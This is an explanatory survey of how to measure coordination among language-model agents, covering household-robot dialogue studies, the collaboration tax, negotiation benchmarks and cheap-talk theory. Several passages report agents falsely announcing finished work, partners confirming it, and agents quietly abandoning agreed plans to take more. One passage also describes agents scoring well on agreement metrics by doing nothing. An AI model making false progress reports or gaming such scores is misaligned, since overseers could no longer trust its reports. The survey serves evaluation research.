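| Compatible | Success | One robot puts a toy pineapple on a counter and tells its partner to put the toy food next to it. They finish the task. | Neither score shows whether the messages helped |
| Compatible | Failure | Two robots wrongly agree that they have moved a kettle, and go on to the next stage together. | A high alignment score hides the failure |
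| Incompatible | Success | Two robots set off for the same plate. One gets there first and puts it away. | A high success rate hides the wasted trip |
| Incompatible | Failure | One agent keeps asking its partner to put objects on the table, but makes no move to pick them up itself. | Neither score shows whether the clash caused the failure |

### Two household robots, silent and talking

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür gave a four-legged robot and a humanoid shared chores, such as moving several objects to another room in a set order. Only the humanoid could clean things, fill them, pour them, or switch them on and off. The robots started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of what it had seen. The simulator carried out every movement reliably, so a task could not fail because a robot moved badly.

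Some pairs had no way to send messages. In *costed* dialogue, a robot that sent a message gave up a physical action to do so. In *free* dialogue, it could attach a message to any action. Each kind of dialogue also had a version that encouraged the robots to talk more. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlling both robots, the results were:

| Condition | Messages per task | Conflict rate | Success rate | Average share of task completed |
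|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0.941 | 0.706 | 0.755 |
| Costed | 3.76 | 0.015 | 0.529 | 0.716 |
| Costed, encouraged | 4.18 | 0.000 | 0.471 | 0.615 |
| Free | 13.35 | 0.224 | 0.412 | 0.520 |
| Free, encouraged | 19.15 | 0.014 | 0.392 | 0.410 |

Dialogue that used up actions almost eliminated conflict, but the robots succeeded less often. The lost actions can't fully explain this, because the robots did even worse when messages didn't use up actions.

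The same pattern appeared with two other models. Costed dialogue lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's conflict rate by 60 percentage points and its success rate by 37. Mistral Large's conflict rate fell by 41 points and its success rate by 5. All three models are old, so newer ones may handle dialogue better.

The number of tasks behind these results is unclear. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür ran 100 tasks and say they dropped 20 that did not finish in at least one of the dialogue conditions, leaving 80. But 80 tasks cannot give a success rate of 0.706. All five success rates would fit a sample of 51, in which case costed dialogue lost nine more tasks than it gained.

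### A conflict rate that measures similarity

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür count a conflict when both robots choose the same action on the same object. Their conflict rate is therefore the raw agreement rate, calculated over the moments when both robots choose a new action. A plain similarity score, which is one reading of the Reasoning Alignment Score, would rate the silent robots as 94% aligned and the robots with costed dialogue as 1.5% aligned. Household chores usually require compatible actions rather than matching ones.

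The conflict rate is also an imperfect measure of incompatibility. Read literally, its definition counts it as a conflict when two robots both sensibly wait, but not when one robot closes a cabinet just as its partner reaches for it.

It also excludes moments when only one robot is choosing. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) used the same set of household tasks and found that two agents rarely choose at the same moment. If that was also true here, the 94% may describe only a few decisions per task. One would be the first, when two copies of a model read the same instruction and are likely to make the same choice. Having so few simultaneous decisions might explain how the robots completed most of their tasks despite so much apparent conflict.

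### Talking about things neither robot has seen

To find out why dialogue hurt, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared what the robots had seen with what they had been told. *Observation convergence* is the number of things both robots have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen. *Belief convergence* also counts what a robot has heard from its partner. The *alignment gap* is belief convergence minus observation convergence, so it shows whether the messages brought the robots' beliefs closer together.

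Suppose robot A has seen a cup, a plate and a lamp, while robot B has seen only the cup and the plate. Observation convergence is 2/3, and the messages change the other measures as follows:

| Messages | A's beliefs | B's beliefs | Belief convergence | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cup, plate, lamp | Cup, plate | 2/3 | 0 |
| A mentions the lamp | Cup, plate, lamp | Cup, plate, lamp | 1 | +1/3 |
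| A mentions a kettle that neither has seen | Cup, plate, lamp | Cup, plate, kettle | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| A mentions the kettle, then B does | Cup, plate, lamp, kettle | Cup, plate, kettle | 3/4 | +1/12 |

Mentioning an unseen kettle lowers belief convergence because the formula adds the kettle to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's. If the receiver then repeats the claim, convergence rises above its starting point, even if there is no kettle. Agents can therefore score higher by sharing a false belief.

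Costed dialogue produced an alignment gap of −0.15, which became +0.19 when Dongre and Hakkani-Tür excluded things that neither robot had seen. For free dialogue, the same exclusion changed the gap from −0.05 to +0.06. Accurate messages brought the robots' beliefs together, but talk about unseen things more than cancelled the benefit.

Between 60% and 69% of the things the robots mentioned were things neither of them had seen. In costed dialogue, only 12% of mentions were of something the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Some of the unseen things were real objects that the robots expected to find because the instructions named them, so the share they invented was lower than 60–69%.

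The silent robots had the highest belief convergence, at 0.92, because they had explored most of the same places. High convergence is not necessarily good, since two robots that split up to search a house would see fewer of the same things and might finish sooner.

The analysis also does not prove that the unseen things caused the failures, because it removed them only from a calculation, not from the conversation. Szlatincsán and colleagues tested something closer to perfect messages with four other models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Their agents automatically exchanged accurate information about objects whenever they were in the same room. This cut the time needed by up to 25% but hardly changed the success rate.

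False reports of progress may have done more direct damage. In several of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's costed runs, one robot announced that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the task unfinished. Silent robots given the same tasks completed the remaining steps.

In the kettle task, the robots had to take a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a dining-room chair. One robot immediately reported, falsely, that it had moved the kettle. Its partner had just looked for the kettle without finding it, but confirmed the report. When the first robot then said it could not find the kettle, the partner insisted that this stage was already complete. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack as well. Finally, the partner said it was placing the kettle on a chair. The pair completed none of the task, whereas the silent robots had completed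 83% of it.

### Comparing a team with one well-informed agent

An evaluator can estimate what coordination costs by giving all the team's information to a single agent. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, define the tax as

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{pair}}$$

where $S_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score of one agent with all the information, and $S_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two agents that have part of it each and can talk. They tested 11 models on 32 puzzles, with scores from 0 to 1. The spatial puzzles included mazes, the relational ones included questions about family trees, and the constraint puzzles included scheduling.

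Merging two partial descriptions takes some reasoning even without a partner. To measure this, Sun and colleagues also gave one agent both of the partial views that a pair would receive. The average scores were:

| Who solves the puzzle | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the full information | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent with both partial views | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
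| Two agents with one view each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

The tax on the spatial puzzles is 0.748 − 0.426 = 0.322. Merging the views accounts for 0.049 of this. The other 0.273, or 85%, appears only when two agents have to do the merging together. Across models and puzzles, Sun and colleagues found that the tax averaged 44% of the single agent's score on spatial puzzles, 24% on relational ones and 15% on constraint ones.

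Pairs often agreed with each other and still performed poorly. In one maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposed moving one square to the right. The second copy repeated the proposal, the first agreed, and the second declared the task finished. The pair scored 0.083. In another puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns when it listed the walls on its map. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two settled on a route based on the wrong map.

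A score for matching routes would be perfect in both cases. The tax reveals the loss but not its cause, so Sun and colleagues had a model check each conversation for four behaviours:

1. Every claim came from something one of the agents had been shown.
2. At least one agent asked the other a specific question.
3. An agent combined the facts from both views before proposing an answer.
4. The agent receiving the proposal worked through it again before the pair finished.

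Two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these four behaviours, and about 13% had all four. Instructions that required all four recovered about 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). This recovery is better evidence that the behaviours matter than their absence from failed conversations is, because the instructions changed the behaviour while the models and puzzles stayed the same.

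The tax is harder to interpret when the agents are different models, because it is measured against the stronger model's solo score. Some of the tax may therefore come from the weaker model's difficulty with the puzzles rather than poor coordination. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932, and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352. A mixed pair scored 0.756 when GPT-4.1-nano spoke first and 0.706 when GPT-5 did, both above the midpoint of the same-model scores, 0.642.

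The comparison also needs a task that one agent could do alone. If only the humanoid can fill a kettle, the evaluator first has to create a single agent with both robots' abilities.

### How much of the work contributed?

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, propose a measure of how much of a team's effort led to its success. Their teams of 3 to 20 agents have different skills and work together in an online role-playing game. The measure, *causal collaboration effectiveness* (CCE), takes three steps:

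1. A language model identifies the actions that directly achieved the goal.
2. It works backwards one round at a time, marking each earlier action that helped make an already marked action possible.
3. The evaluator divides the number of marked actions by the number of all actions, including messages.

In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard had to produce a magic staff. The lumberjack's logs became sticks, which became part of the staff. Of the team's 27 actions, 12 contributed, so the CCE was 12/27, or 0.44. Doing the same calculation for each agent can show whether one of them did nearly all the useful work.

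A failed task has a CCE of 0 by definition, so a team that ends one item short gets the same score as a team that did nothing. CCE therefore cannot be used to determine what went wrong.

The zeros also make the averages easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average CCE, 0.320, which Shu and colleagues interpret as meaning that less than a third of its actions contributed. But it failed 48% of the tasks, and its average on the tasks it completed was 0.609, so most of its actions on those tasks did contribute. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall average, 0.294, but a higher one on successful tasks, 0.653, because it succeeded less often but wasted less effort when it did. An evaluator should report the success rate and the CCE on successful tasks separately.

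The marking seems reasonably reliable, as a person agreed with the model on 69 of 84 judgements (kappa 0.64). Shu and colleagues told the model to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, so they consider CCE an upper limit on the share of useful actions. However, CCE may give no credit for a sensible precaution, such as sending a scout to check a cave that turns out to be empty, if it contributes nothing to the final result.

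*AgentWorld* shows that dialogue can also raise success. Gemini 3 Flash teams succeeded in 52.0% of tasks with chat and 22.9% without it. Chat may have helped these teams more than the household robots because the game's tasks depend on agents with different skills passing items to each other, whereas the silent robots could find many things by exploring. The difference may also arise because Gemini 3 Flash is a newer model. Neither study tested these explanations.

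A task's own scoring can separate coordination from other progress. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built a survival game in which some achievements require agents to act together or take over from each other. At the hardest setting, the teams earned these shares of the available reward:

| Team | Ordinary achievements | Coordinated achievements | All achievements |
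|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |

Gemini scored higher overall, and most of its lead came from coordination, which the overall scores don't show. In an initial test, Tessera and colleagues found that mixed teams made more ordinary progress but less coordinated progress than teams of a single model, a trade-off that an overall score could hide completely.

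### What if developers train agents to agree?

A developer with an alignment score may want to train agents to raise it, or to choose the pair with the highest score. Either approach can lead to agents that agree but aren't useful.

Agents can score well by using a safe default. If the score only penalises clashes, they can get full marks by doing nothing. Two robots that always wait at a junction never collide, and a household robot that stops working never reaches for its partner's plate. If the score rewards matching, agents can do well by always choosing the same action, whatever the situation.

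Something similar happens when developers train a single model to agree with itself. Some methods sample many answers to a question and reward those that match the majority, because this requires no answer key. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this training mathematically. In their simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample matches it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and a third answer 10% of the time. The average reward is

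$$0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average, so the wrong answer, which earns 0.5, becomes more common and the right answer, which earns 0.4, becomes rarer. Without some pressure to keep exploring, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. Two copies of a model rewarded for matching each other would face the same incentive.

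Hwang and Hwang found that a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among a model's samples on mathematics problems, but made its individual answers less accurate. They also proved that exploration which treats all answers alike can't turn a wrong majority into a right one.

A model may even find an answer that produces agreement on every question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training on majority votes eventually collapsed, apparently because the model had learned to give the same kind of incorrect but consistent answer as its final result. Agreement was high, but performance on mathematics tests fell substantially.

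Agents can also agree and fail because one defers to the other's bad suggestion. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) gives an example with four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The agents have to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over U, in case there is an odd number behind it, and 9, in case there is a vowel. One agent plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests adding 8. Turning over 8 is useless because the rule allows anything behind an even number. If the agent accepts the suggestion, the two agree completely but fail to test the rule.

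An operator can end up selecting deferential agents even if nobody trains agents to defer. Suppose a leader makes 100 proposals, 70 of them right, and the operator is choosing between two partners for it. One accepts every proposal. The other challenges 20 of the 30 wrong proposals and 5 of the 70 right ones. Discussion turns 12 of the wrong proposals into right answers, and the other 13 challenges end in disagreement.

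| Partner | Agreements | Agreements on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 70 |
| Challenges some proposals | 87 | 77 |

An operator who looks only at agreement would choose the partner that accepts everything, and get seven fewer right answers.

Language models already show some of this tendency. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites research in which agents that deferred to each other settled too early and were less accurate than single agents. Asking for accuracy may not prevent this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that offered agents a reward for correct answers, and found that it did not appear to reduce how often they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one during a debate.

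Developers can reward something other than agreement. Nath and Krishnaswamy trained agents to succeed at the task and penalized them if their response changed when a prompt told them that their partner's suggestion would not help. The training did not reward agreement, but the agents still reached more common ground than agents trained by standard methods. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards agents for sharing and requesting useful information, and scores each agent's private answer.

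Developers who train agents on how well they work together can also require them to complete the task. Zhou and colleagues had a model derive rules of cooperation from failed runs, then trained agents only on runs that both succeeded and followed the rules. One rule was "Wait for partner", which two agents could follow without finishing the task if each waited for the other forever. Across four models, this training raised success on household tasks by an average of 4.5% over the best earlier method.

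## What changes when the agents want different things?

The robots lifting the load had the same goal but different policies, so a clearer message, such as a request for an upward push, might have been enough to coordinate them. If they belonged to different companies and the follower's owner wanted it to save battery power, the follower could understand the request perfectly and still leave the hard work to the leader.

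Agents with different goals often have some interests in common. For example, two companies whose agents move a load together both want to avoid dropping it. Economists call these situations *mixed-motive*. When the agents' decisions clash, an evaluator can't always tell whether their policies or their goals were the cause. One way to find out is to rerun the task with both agents instructed to maximise their combined score. If most of the clashes disappear, the goals were probably responsible.

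When goals differ, failing to agree can be the right result. If a buyer's agent can pay at most 100 and a seller's agent needs at least 120, no price suits both. If the seller needs only 80, any price in between leaves both sides better off. They then have a *surplus* of 20 to divide. At a price of 82, the buyer gets 18 of it and the seller gets 2. An agreement rate counts this as a full success, even if the seller's agent just gave in.

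Agreement rate alone can be a misleading measure of how well agents negotiate. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 language models as negotiators, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, but scored only 0.52 for surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed slightly less often and scored 0.69. The benchmark also includes cases where no deal is possible, and records how often an agent recognises this and refuses.

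### Why a biased sender exaggerates

Different goals also affect how much a message can convey. The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its simplest version, a sender knows a number $t$, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender sends a message, and a receiver who doesn't know $t$ chooses an action $y$. Their payoffs are

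$$U_{\text{receiver}} = -(y - t)^2, \qquad U_{\text{sender}} = -(y - t - b)^2$$

The receiver wants $y$ to equal $t$, while the sender wants it to equal $t + b$, where $b$ is the sender's *bias*. For example, a delivery robot might tell a dispatcher how urgent its load is, and the dispatcher decides how much priority to give the load. Both want urgent loads to go first, but the robot always wants slightly more priority for its load than the dispatcher does.

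Suppose $b$ is 1/40, or 0.025, and the dispatcher believes whatever number it receives. A robot with an urgency of 0.5 will report 0.525. If the dispatcher expects this and subtracts 0.025, the robot will report 0.55 instead. Whatever fixed amount the dispatcher subtracts, the robot gains by adding more, so exact numbers can't stay credible.

Broad categories can give the robot a reason to report honestly. Suppose it can report only that its urgency is low (0 to 0.1), moderate (0.1 to 0.3), high (0.3 to 0.6) or critical (0.6 to 1). The dispatcher's best response is the midpoint of the reported category, so it chooses 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 or 0.8. A robot with an urgency of 0.29 would ideally get 0.315. If it honestly reports "moderate", it gets 0.2, which is 0.115 too low. If it exaggerates and reports "high", it gets 0.45, which is 0.135 too high. The robot therefore reports honestly, because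 0.2 is closer to its ideal.

At the boundary between two categories, the sender must be indifferent between them. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that each category must therefore be $4b$ wider than the one below it. If the two were equally wide, their midpoints would be equally far from the boundary, and the sender would prefer the higher one. Widening the upper category by $4b$ raises its midpoint by $2b$, which is just enough to make the sender indifferent.

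This limits the number of categories. Even if the lowest has almost no width, $N$ categories take up $4b(1 + 2 + \dots + (N-1)) = 2bN(N-1)$, which must be less than 1. The largest number that fits is

$$N(b) = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For $b = 1/40$, the square root is $\sqrt{81} = 9$, and the result is 4. For $b = 1/4$, the square root is 3 and the result is 1. A single category covers every possible value, so the message conveys nothing.

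*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses exact categories of this kind as a benchmark for advice from language models. The table combines three of its cases with the two above. The last column shows how much the messages reduce the receiver's average squared error:

| Bias $b$ | Credible categories | Widths | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | From 0.023 to 0.263 | 96% |
| 1/40 | 4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 90% |
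| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 58% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Coarse messages can still be very useful. But a receiver that ignores a strongly biased sender may be acting sensibly, so a low score for positive listening does not necessarily indicate a fault.

### How far does the formula apply?

The formula assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias, that the bias is constant, and that both agents reason perfectly. It also assumes that the sender sends a single message about one number, that it can send any message without penalty, and that the receiver cannot check the message. Even under these assumptions, $N$ is only a maximum, because the receiver may ignore every message. The sender then has no reason to make its messages informative, and neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

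Relaxing these assumptions can allow more communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a case in which even making the channel slightly unreliable helps. With a bias of 1/10 and a perfect channel, only two categories are credible. Suppose instead that the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one, and that nearly all possible messages mean "very low". A receiver that gets "very low" must allow for an error, so it chooses 0.1 instead of 0.02. That makes honest low reports more attractive to the sender, and three categories become credible. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The gain is tiny, but it shows that lower bit-level fidelity can lead to better decisions.

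*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) proves that a long exchange of messages can improve results for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, including those above 1/4, where a single message conveys nothing. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which human senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and others in which receivers trusted biased messages too much.

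Chergui and colleagues apply the formula to agents that manage a mobile network, such as one that saves energy and one that protects service quality. They treat $\log_2 N$ as the maximum number of bits that one agent can credibly convey to another. With four categories the maximum is 2 bits, although the four unequal categories above convey only 1.85 bits on average. A faster link doesn't raise the limit, because the limit comes from the difference in goals.

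This prediction comes from the model, not from measurements of language models. To apply it to real agents, an engineer would first have to express the agents' goals on a common scale and estimate $b$. Chergui and colleagues say that adapting such limits to agents that reason imperfectly is an open problem.

### Negotiating over shared resources

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) measured how language models behave when their goals conflict to a known degree. They ran 720 games in which two agents drew on a shared supply of three resources. Each agent had its own budget and three private projects that turned resources into points, and was told to maximise its own total. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before both bought resources simultaneously. If their combined demand for any resource exceeded the supply, both scored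 zero for the round.

The degree of conflict is the *compatibility ratio*:

$$\frac{M}{V_1 + V_2}$$

$M$ is the most the agents can earn together, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the most each could earn if it had the whole supply to itself. The ratio $M/(V_1+V_2)$ is 1 when both agents can have their best result at once. In one game, either agent could earn 20 points by taking all ten units of the cheapest resource, but together they could earn at most 21, so the ratio is 21/40, or about 0.53.

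Yao and colleagues used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They kept only games in which every model could find the best plan alone with full information. *Joint efficiency* is the agents' combined reward divided by $M$. Since $M$ already accounts for the conflict, agents can reach 100% at every ratio.

To find out how much messages helped, Yao and colleagues compared same-model pairs with and without them:

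| Compatibility ratio | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, talking | Demand exceeded supply, silent | Demand exceeded supply, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Messages helped a great deal even under strong conflict, which may seem surprising given the Crawford–Sobel result. One likely reason is that both agents lose everything if their purchases clash, so an agent that plans to buy six units of stone usually wants its partner to know. The delivery robot, in contrast, gains if the dispatcher overestimates its urgency.

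Pairs that exchanged no messages did poorly even when their goals were fully compatible. Several plans could be equally good, and each agent might follow a different one, much as strangers do in Cat and Dog.

### Mixed pairs did well

When Yao and colleagues included mixed pairs, demand exceeded supply in 24.7% of rounds under strong conflict and 6.9% with compatible goals. Both figures are lower than for same-model pairs alone. Joint efficiency with messages was as follows:

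| Pair | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, two copies | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two copies | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, two copies | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% |

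Claude and GPT-5 mini did better together than either did with a copy of itself, at all three ratios. The opposite usually happened in cross-play on Cat and Dog, where the agents could not discuss what the light meant. Yao and colleagues suggest that different behaviour helps when agents compete for the same resources. Under strong conflict, the mixed pair did better than two copies of GPT-5 mini because it exceeded the supply in fewer rounds (10.6% against 22.7%), although it reached the best joint result slightly less often (34.4% against 38.4%).

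The advantage did not hold in every case. When the agents had compatible goals, pairing Qwen with a stronger model was less efficient than pairing two copies of the stronger model. The study used only three models, none of them a current flagship.

### Four ways to miss a good agreement

Yao and colleagues trace the remaining losses to four kinds of failure, one of which is a lack of shared history. When one agent's memory was erased after every round, pairs of Qwen reached the best joint result 7.7 percentage points less often, and pairs of GPT-5 mini 6.3 points less often. Claude did slightly better without the history, perhaps because it used more of the available conversation in each round.

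Past rounds can also lead agents to stick with a poor plan, which Yao and colleagues call *stubborn anchoring*. When the game stayed the same from round to round, agents almost never repeated a plan that had exceeded the supply. But if a plan had worked and could have been better, they repeated it unchanged 29.2% of the time. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness, in which opening offers largely determined the final deal even though agents accurately inferred what the other side wanted.

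The agents also settled for equal splits without checking whether these suited their projects. They asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result.

Agents agreed on quantities and then bought something else. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the agents failing to connect their final decisions with what they had said earlier. In some cases, an agent worked out a new plan from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the split it had proposed. In others, after its partner had accepted the original plan, the agent switched to one that would earn it more.

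The second pattern might be deliberate. When agents share a goal, a broken agreement is usually a mistake, but here an agent could be trying to take more than its agreed share. Yao and colleagues leave distinguishing failed communication from rational defection to future work.

To compare agents' stated plans with their actions, they had a language model read each round's messages and purchases. It marked a round if an agent had publicly indicated what it would buy and then bought something materially different without warning. It marked 17.1% of all rounds, 7.4% of rounds with the best joint result and 41.7% of rounds where demand exceeded supply. The model's labels matched human labels moderately well (kappa 0.63), but the sample was only 40 rounds.

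This measure divides by all rounds, including those in which nobody committed to anything, so it is not the complement of the follow-through rate, and the agents did not necessarily keep 82.9% of their commitments. It is also stricter, because even a tentative statement such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" can count as a commitment.

### When each agent can see the other's projects

Would the agents do better if they had nothing to hide? Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games with GPT-5 mini and Qwen, and showed both agents all the projects before they talked:

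| Result | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Demand exceeded supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal split with a poor result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor plan repeated, where improvement was possible | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Conflicting beliefs about the situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Stated plan abandoned | 14.8% | 13.8% |

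Giving the agents full information almost eliminated conflicting beliefs and made clashes less common. But the agents found the best joint result no more often than before, and they abandoned their stated plans about as often. They also repeated poor plans twice as often, apparently because they agreed on something early and saw no need to reconsider it.

Telling an agent to think harder about its partner did not help either. In 20 games under strong conflict, Claude and Qwen reached the best joint result in 16.3% of rounds with that instruction and 20.7% without it. An instruction to begin by sharing project details raised the figure to 28.8%. With so few games, these differences are uncertain.

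### Measures for mixed motives

The game with a ratio of 0.53 shows why an evaluator needs more than one measure. These are four of its possible outcomes, calculated from the published projects:

| Purchases | Agent 1's points | Agent 2's points | Joint efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes all ten cheap units, and agent 2 uses other resources | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Each takes five, and agent 1 also buys three of the most expensive units | 11 | 10 | 100% |
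| Each takes five and buys nothing else | 8 | 10 | 86% |
| Each tries to take all ten | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last outcome would get a perfect raw agreement score because both agents make the same purchase. Any of the first three could have a perfect follow-through rate, since the agents might have agreed on that outcome and then done what they agreed to do.

Joint efficiency identifies the waste in the third outcome and the disaster in the fourth. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) defines it for any number of agents as

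$$\text{Eff}(\hat{o}) = \frac{\sum_i v_i(\hat{o})}{\sum_i v_i(o^*)}$$

where $v_i$ is the value of an outcome to agent $i$, $\hat{o}$ is the outcome they reached and $o^*$ is the one with the highest total value. Adding the values makes sense only if they are on a common scale. If one company counts profit in euros and another in cents, the second will dominate the total.

Efficiency doesn't show how the agents divide the value, so the evaluator should also report each side's share. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. Claude came close to the maximum joint value in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. But many of Claude's deals were lopsided, and the two models reached deals that were both efficient and fair at almost the same rate, 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

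Shares are best calculated over the whole relationship, because two agents may reasonably take turns getting the larger reward, which would look unfair in any single round. But turn-taking rarely explains the imbalances in Yao and colleagues' games. Where the projects stayed the same, the agents alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of games.

The evaluator should also report how often outcomes harm all the agents, such as when demand exceeds supply. Like the coordination failure rate, this measure shows severe failures that an average can hide.

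When time matters, the evaluator should subtract the value lost to delay before calculating efficiency. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply-chain bargaining, language models agreed 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers, and they lost 33.8% of the surplus once delay was included.

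## What changes with more than two agents?

A group's success can depend on every agent at once, but most measures of agreement compare two agents at a time and average the results. For example, ten robots carrying a platform can drop it because one lets go, even if the other nine work together perfectly.

### When the pairs look fine

Suppose the ten robots have to carry the platform through the same door. They form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If nine head for the left door and one for the right, 36 pairs match, which is 80%, but the robots don't get the platform through either door. With one outlier among 100 robots, 98% of pairs match and the attempt still fails. The coordination index can also be high when the group fails, since it too averages over pairs.

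One average can describe very different groups. These two records cover 100 attempts in a room with ten doors:

| What the ten robots do | Average pairwise agreement | Attempts in which all ten match |
|---|---|---|
| One robot picks a different door from the rest every time | 80% | 0 |
| All ten match 80 times, and all pick different doors the other 20 times | 80% | 80 |

A high average can also hide two opposed blocs, especially if the evaluator scores only the pairs that exchange messages. Suppose the robots form two teams of five. Each robot is linked to all its teammates, and a single link joins the teams, making 21 links. If one team goes left and the other goes right, 20 of the 21 linked pairs match (95%), but only 20 of all 45 pairs do (44%).

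Some conflicts among three or more agents don't appear in any pair. If a bridge can hold only two robots, any two of three robots can cross together safely, but all three would break it. An evaluator therefore needs a compatibility function for the whole joint action, $c(a_1, \dots, a_n, x)$, and should report how often the agents' decisions are compatible under it. Also reporting the size of the largest agreeing group and each agent's average agreement with the others makes splits and outliers easier to find.

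The group score naturally falls as groups grow. If each agent independently does its part 98% of the time, all of them do so 82% of the time in a group of ten, but only 13% of the time in a group of 100.

### Three agents in a ring

Agreements between pairs can also contradict each other. Suppose robots A, B and C are planning when to start work. A and B agree that B will start ten minutes after A, B and C agree that C will start ten minutes after B, and C and A agree that A will start ten minutes after C.

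Each pair can find two start times that satisfy its own agreement, but no three start times satisfy all three agreements. If A starts at 0, B has to start at 10 and C at 20, which would require A to start at 30. An evaluator who tested each pair separately would miss the conflict.

This conflict can only occur when the links between robots form a loop. Without the link between C and A, the robots form a chain, and each can set its time to suit the one before. In a loop, the last link leads back to a robot whose time is already fixed, so the agreed differences have to add up to zero, but here they add up to 30 minutes.

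A connected network has this many independent loops:

$$\text{links} - \text{agents} + 1$$

The ring has 3 links − 3 agents + 1 = 1 independent loop, and the chain has 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Five agents that all talk to each other have ten links and therefore six independent loops, each of which could contain a contradiction.

### Comparing only what neighbours share

Heterogeneous agents may not even keep track of the same things. Chergui and colleagues deal with this by using a *cellular sheaf*, a mathematical structure that gives each agent its own set of beliefs and each link its own shared vocabulary. On each link, both agents translate the relevant part of their beliefs into that vocabulary, and the method compares only the translations. The total disagreement is

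$$D = \sum_{(i,j)} \left\| F_{i \to ij}(x_i) - F_{j \to ij}(x_j) \right\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is what agent $i$ believes and $F_{i \to ij}$ is its translation for the link with agent $j$. Chergui and colleagues also give more weight to links between agents that trust each other.

Suppose A rates a load's weight as 5 out of 10 and the floor's slipperiness as 2. B can't sense the floor and rates the weight as 6. C can't sense the weight and rates the slipperiness as 4. A and B differ by 1 on weight, A and C differ by 2 on slipperiness, and B and C rated no property in common. The sum of the squared differences is 1² + 2² = 5.

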